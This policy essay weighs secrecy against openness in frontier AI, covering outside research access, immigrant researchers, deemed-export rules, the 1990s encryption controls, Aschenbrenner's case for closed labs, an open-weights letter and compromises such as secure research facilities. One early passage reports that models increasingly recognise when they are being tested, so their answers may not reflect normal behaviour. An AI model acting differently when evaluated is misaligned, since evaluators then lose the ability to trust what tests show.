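Outside researchers find problems that developers miss. OpenAI changed its API after a team led by a Google DeepMind researcher recovered part of an OpenAI model. The access outside researchers need depends on what they are studying. Anyone with an account can test a model's answers, but studying its inner workings requires the weights, and finding out why it behaves as it does may also require the training data.

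Defences against distillation, such as hiding a model's reasoning or altering its answers, already make tests through an ordinary account less reliable. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, so their answers to a researcher's prompts may not reliably show how they behave in normal use.

Safety researchers can study open-weight models instead of closed ones, but open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones and may have different faults. If American companies stopped publishing weights, researchers would increasingly have to study Chinese models.

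### Slower engineering

Researchers work more slowly if they need approval to run code on the weights or can't connect to the internet. No good public measurement shows how much more slowly, but simple arithmetic shows how much it would matter. If security slows a developer's progress by a fraction s and its rivals continue as before, then

lead lost each year = 12 × s months.

A 10% slowdown in progress would shorten the lead over rivals by 1.2 months a year. A 25% slowdown would shorten it by three months a year, using up a seven-month lead in 28 months. Tighter security would still protect the lead if it prevented leaks that would have helped rivals catch up by more than the slowdown does. That would be enough to justify strict security, but it could be justified even without a net gain, because this calculation leaves out harms such as a stolen model helping someone attack a power grid.

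### How much American AI research depends on immigrants

The best recent figures come from The Economist, which sampled 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It used the country of each author's first degree as a stand-in for birthplace. Among authors at American institutions, about 35% had earned their first degree in China and about the same share in the United States, so roughly two-thirds had started their studies abroad.

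| Measure | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at US institutions with a Chinese first degree | 27% | About 35% |
| Authors at US institutions with an American first degree | 31% | About 35% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China | About a third | 68% |
| Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree who had returned to China | 12% | 28% |

The first two figures for 2019 come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the rest are from The Economist.

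The proportions may differ inside frontier developers, which publish less. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had a degree from China, but the list includes marketing and design staff. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven came from China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). A rule that admitted only citizens would exclude fewer people than these figures suggest, because many immigrants have become citizens. It would hurt recruitment more than current staffing because, according to Lawfare, non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields.

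### Where researchers go when barriers rise

Most Chinese researchers already in the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, after years of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists, 87 were still in the country. Ten had gone to China and three to other countries. China has also had little success attracting researchers from elsewhere. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had gone the other way.

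But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. There is no sign that security rules drove him out, but a rule that pushed out another person like him could help China more than many thefts would.

Barriers seem to affect people more if they haven't yet moved to the United States. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell 89% between 2017 and 2025, including an 80% drop in the last year. The net inflow remained positive but fell from a 12-month average of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These data exclude researchers in China, whom stricter security would probably affect most.

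Security rules are not the main explanation for the fall. Zeki, the company that collected the data, attributes it to cuts to science funding, less hiring by big companies, and other countries' investment in their own AI, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). In a neighbouring field, foreign physicists who earned American doctorates in 2025 left the US at nearly double the previous year's rate. Zhang's *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (2026) cites a physics institute's report that named funding and visa policy as influences.

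But suspicion does deter some people. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

Keeping Chinese researchers out wouldn't deprive China of a skilled workforce. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) examined the researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Another 80 had spent time at American institutions, and most of them are now in China.

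### Foreign staff and "deemed exports"

US export law already treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule depends on immigration status, which is a poor guide to who is a spy. It doesn't cover permanent US residents, so it would not have restricted the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, who was a permanent resident.

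A company needs a licence only if the technology is controlled for the country in question. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control category for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

This can change suddenly. Under an order issued in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence for two weeks to let its own foreign employees use Mythos 5. A second letter then exempted them and foreign staff at approved partner organisations, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that a customer could make a deemed export if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to a controlled model.

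The legal basis for such a broad order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt doesn't release technology, because the user never sees the weights or source code. Giving someone direct access to the weights probably does release technology. An order limited to weights would therefore be easier to defend in court and wouldn't affect customers, but it could still keep foreign researchers from doing the work a developer hired them for.

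### The rule for university research

Universities have had stronger protection since September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted."

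Under the directive, if national security requires control over federally funded research, the funding agency must classify it, preferably deciding whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive drew on a 1982 study, which found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology but that little of it came through universities and open research. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy for its own research in a 2010 memo, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

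NSDD-189 allows restrictions under other statutes, which could include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published soon after the directive, argued that the directive and its covering memo contained a loophole. The policy also excludes proprietary research. A professor with a federal grant can therefore publish a new training method unless the government classifies it, but nobody has a right to see the methods OpenAI developed for itself.

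Export rules make a similar distinction between open and secret research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts research intended for publication from export controls. If a company keeps the results secret, it loses the exemption and may need licences to share them with foreign staff. A developer that becomes more secretive to keep spies out could thus make it harder for its own researchers to work together.

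### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to try enough of them to break a 40-bit message in three and a half hours.

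Strong encryption spread despite the controls. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later printed the source code in books, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, won court rulings that source code was protected speech, although the appeals court later withdrew its decision to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

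By then companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products used around the world. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to fall back on it. Some controls also remained, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) still applied export rules to published encryption software unless it met certain conditions.

The comparison between encryption and frontier models fails in several ways. A competent programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but building a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and many chips. PGP's source code fit in a few books, while printing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at 1,000 to a page would take 2.8 billion pages. Bernstein's argument may not work for weights, since people can't read them the way they read source code. Encryption also mostly protects its users,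 whereas a model that finds software flaws is as useful for attack as for defence.

The PGP precedent applies better to algorithmic secrets, because a training method can also be short, easy to copy and fairly cheap to reinvent. The precedent is also a reason to be wary of broad restrictions. Under the export controls of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners weaker encryption products, and the June 2026 order ended up cutting off Anthropic's American customers too.

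### The case for closing the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years, which would make even a small lead much more valuable. He thought China could build enough data centres to compete, so America's main advantage would be its methods, which developers were barely protecting. He wanted isolated networks, strict vetting and eventually government-run security. He argued that a secure lead would also give American developers time to slow down and make their systems safe, whereas a close race would tempt them to take risks.

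Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be worth as much to China as having ten times as many chips, or more. RAND cites a rate at which the computation needed for the same performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take about 27 months (8 × log₂10), far longer than the American lead. His estimate therefore depends on a large gap in methods that doesn't yet exist but might open if progress speeds up or secrecy starts to work.

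In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wanted governments to guard the weights of dangerous models much as they guard materials for nuclear weapons. They worried about terrorists and other rogue actors as well as states, and publishing such weights would make them permanently available to everyone. For rival states, they relied mainly on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

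Their argument justifies strong protection for a few dangerous models better than it justifies secrecy about AI research in general. Deterrence even requires rivals to know something about each other's progress, and a government that can't see what its rival is building may assume the worst.

### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They feared that the administration would ban Chinese models, a step several AI executives opposed, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The letter's first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike. The list later grew to 235 and included OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

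The letter's signatories argued that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own. Customers can run the models on their own computers and don't depend on one supplier. Many more people can look for faults, and defenders can use models comparable to their attackers'. They also pointed out that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders knowing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

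They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wanted the government to respond to demonstrated harms and avoid early restrictions. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out servers to people who run open models. Their comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because programmers can find and fix a specific fault in source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to do that.

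Other arguments don't depend on the signatories' interests. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if American rules penalise open models, other countries will lead in them. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups already build on Chinese open models. The June shutdown also gave allied governments more reason to want open models. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends them as a hedge against losing access to American services, but warns that governments could restrict open models too.

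The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Their dispute is over models that Hendrycks and his co-authors consider too dangerous ever to publish. A company can publish one model and guard the weights of another, as OpenAI does. Meta signed the letter while Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran its AI work.

### What divides the two sides

Part of the disagreement is about the size of the American lead. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put it at only 2.7% on one measure in March 2026, which makes strict secrecy look like a large sacrifice for a small advantage. The gap is wider in some dangerous skills. In a 32-step test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Aschenbrenner's supporters can also reply that a small lead is a reason to stop the leaks.

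They also disagree about how long secrets last. A Google employee argued in a memo leaked in 2023 that the company had "no moat" against competitors. At RAND's rate, new methods halve the computing power needed every eight months. If rivals copy or rediscover a developer's newest methods after two months, the developer saves about 16% of its computing power by having them first (1 − 2^(−2/8)). If that takes eight months, it saves half. Security can stop theft but not independent discovery, so a developer should spend most on protecting secrets that rivals are unlikely to discover themselves.

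Published models give users much lower prices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, according to R&D World (2026). Attackers benefit too, as the breaches at South Korean banks suggest. Defenders may not need open weights to keep up. With restricted access to Claude Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. But only about 50 organisations were in that programme, and a small hospital or a foreign water company would have had to wait.

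### Compromises

| Compromise | Costs it largely avoids | Costs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Strict protection for a few assets | Hiring limits and slower work for most staff; most lost publication | Slower work on the protected assets; someone has to choose them well |
| Delayed publication | Permanent loss of knowledge | Slower progress elsewhere; less credit for young researchers |
| Staged release | Defenders going without new tools; public ignorance of what models can do | Unequal access; no protection against theft |
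| Secure facilities for outsiders | Loss of safety research that needs the weights | Few places, slow checks, limits on foreign visitors |

**Guarding a few assets strictly** does the most to limit the damage. If Fellgate applied its toughest vetting only to the 40 people who needed direct access to F5 or its most important training methods, it could hire the other 860 under ordinary rules. This works well for weights, which a developer can list and store in one place, but less well for methods, because nobody knows at first which ideas will matter. Google published the transformer design in 2017, years before its full value was clear. A developer could still publish the general idea of a method and keep secret the details that make it work at scale.

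**Delayed publication** suits findings that become less dangerous on a known schedule. For example, security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A training method has no equivalent fix, so the delay would have to end when rivals caught up or after a set period. Doctoral students would suffer most, because they need publications to find jobs and another team might publish first.

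Export rules affect how a developer should delay publication. Research under a company's own security hold is not "intended to be published" until the hold ends, so foreign colleagues might need licences in the meantime if the technology is controlled. But the Bureau of Industry and Security counts research that goes through voluntary government review as intended for publication once its authors release it in line with the review. Cryptographers have tried voluntary review. In 1981 a study group recommended that they send papers to the NSA before publication. George Davida, whose cipher device had received a secrecy order three years earlier, was the only member to dissent.

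**Staged release** gives defenders a head start while keeping a model from most attackers. It has worked fairly well for hacking skills, as Mozilla's results show. A developer could use it for open weights by first offering a model through an API, then publishing the weights once comparable ones were available. Even a short delay matters commercially, though. According to R&D World, one tracker put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, so a 30-day government review could take up more than half that time. Staged release also doesn't make the weights any harder to steal.

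Secure facilities would let outside researchers study the weights without taking a copy. The Senate's proposed NSA test-bed could become one, and METR's staff already have similar access inside Anthropic. These facilities could work like the Census Bureau's secure rooms, where approved researchers analyse confidential records and officials check the results before they leave. The same check should be practical for AI research, because a table of results takes up only a few kilobytes, compared with terabytes for a set of weights.

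Developers would still decide whom to admit, and they might prefer researchers unlikely to embarrass them. An independent panel could choose the projects instead, and the developer could object only on security grounds. Foreign researchers would remain the hardest case, since a new order like the one in June could shut them out mid-project.
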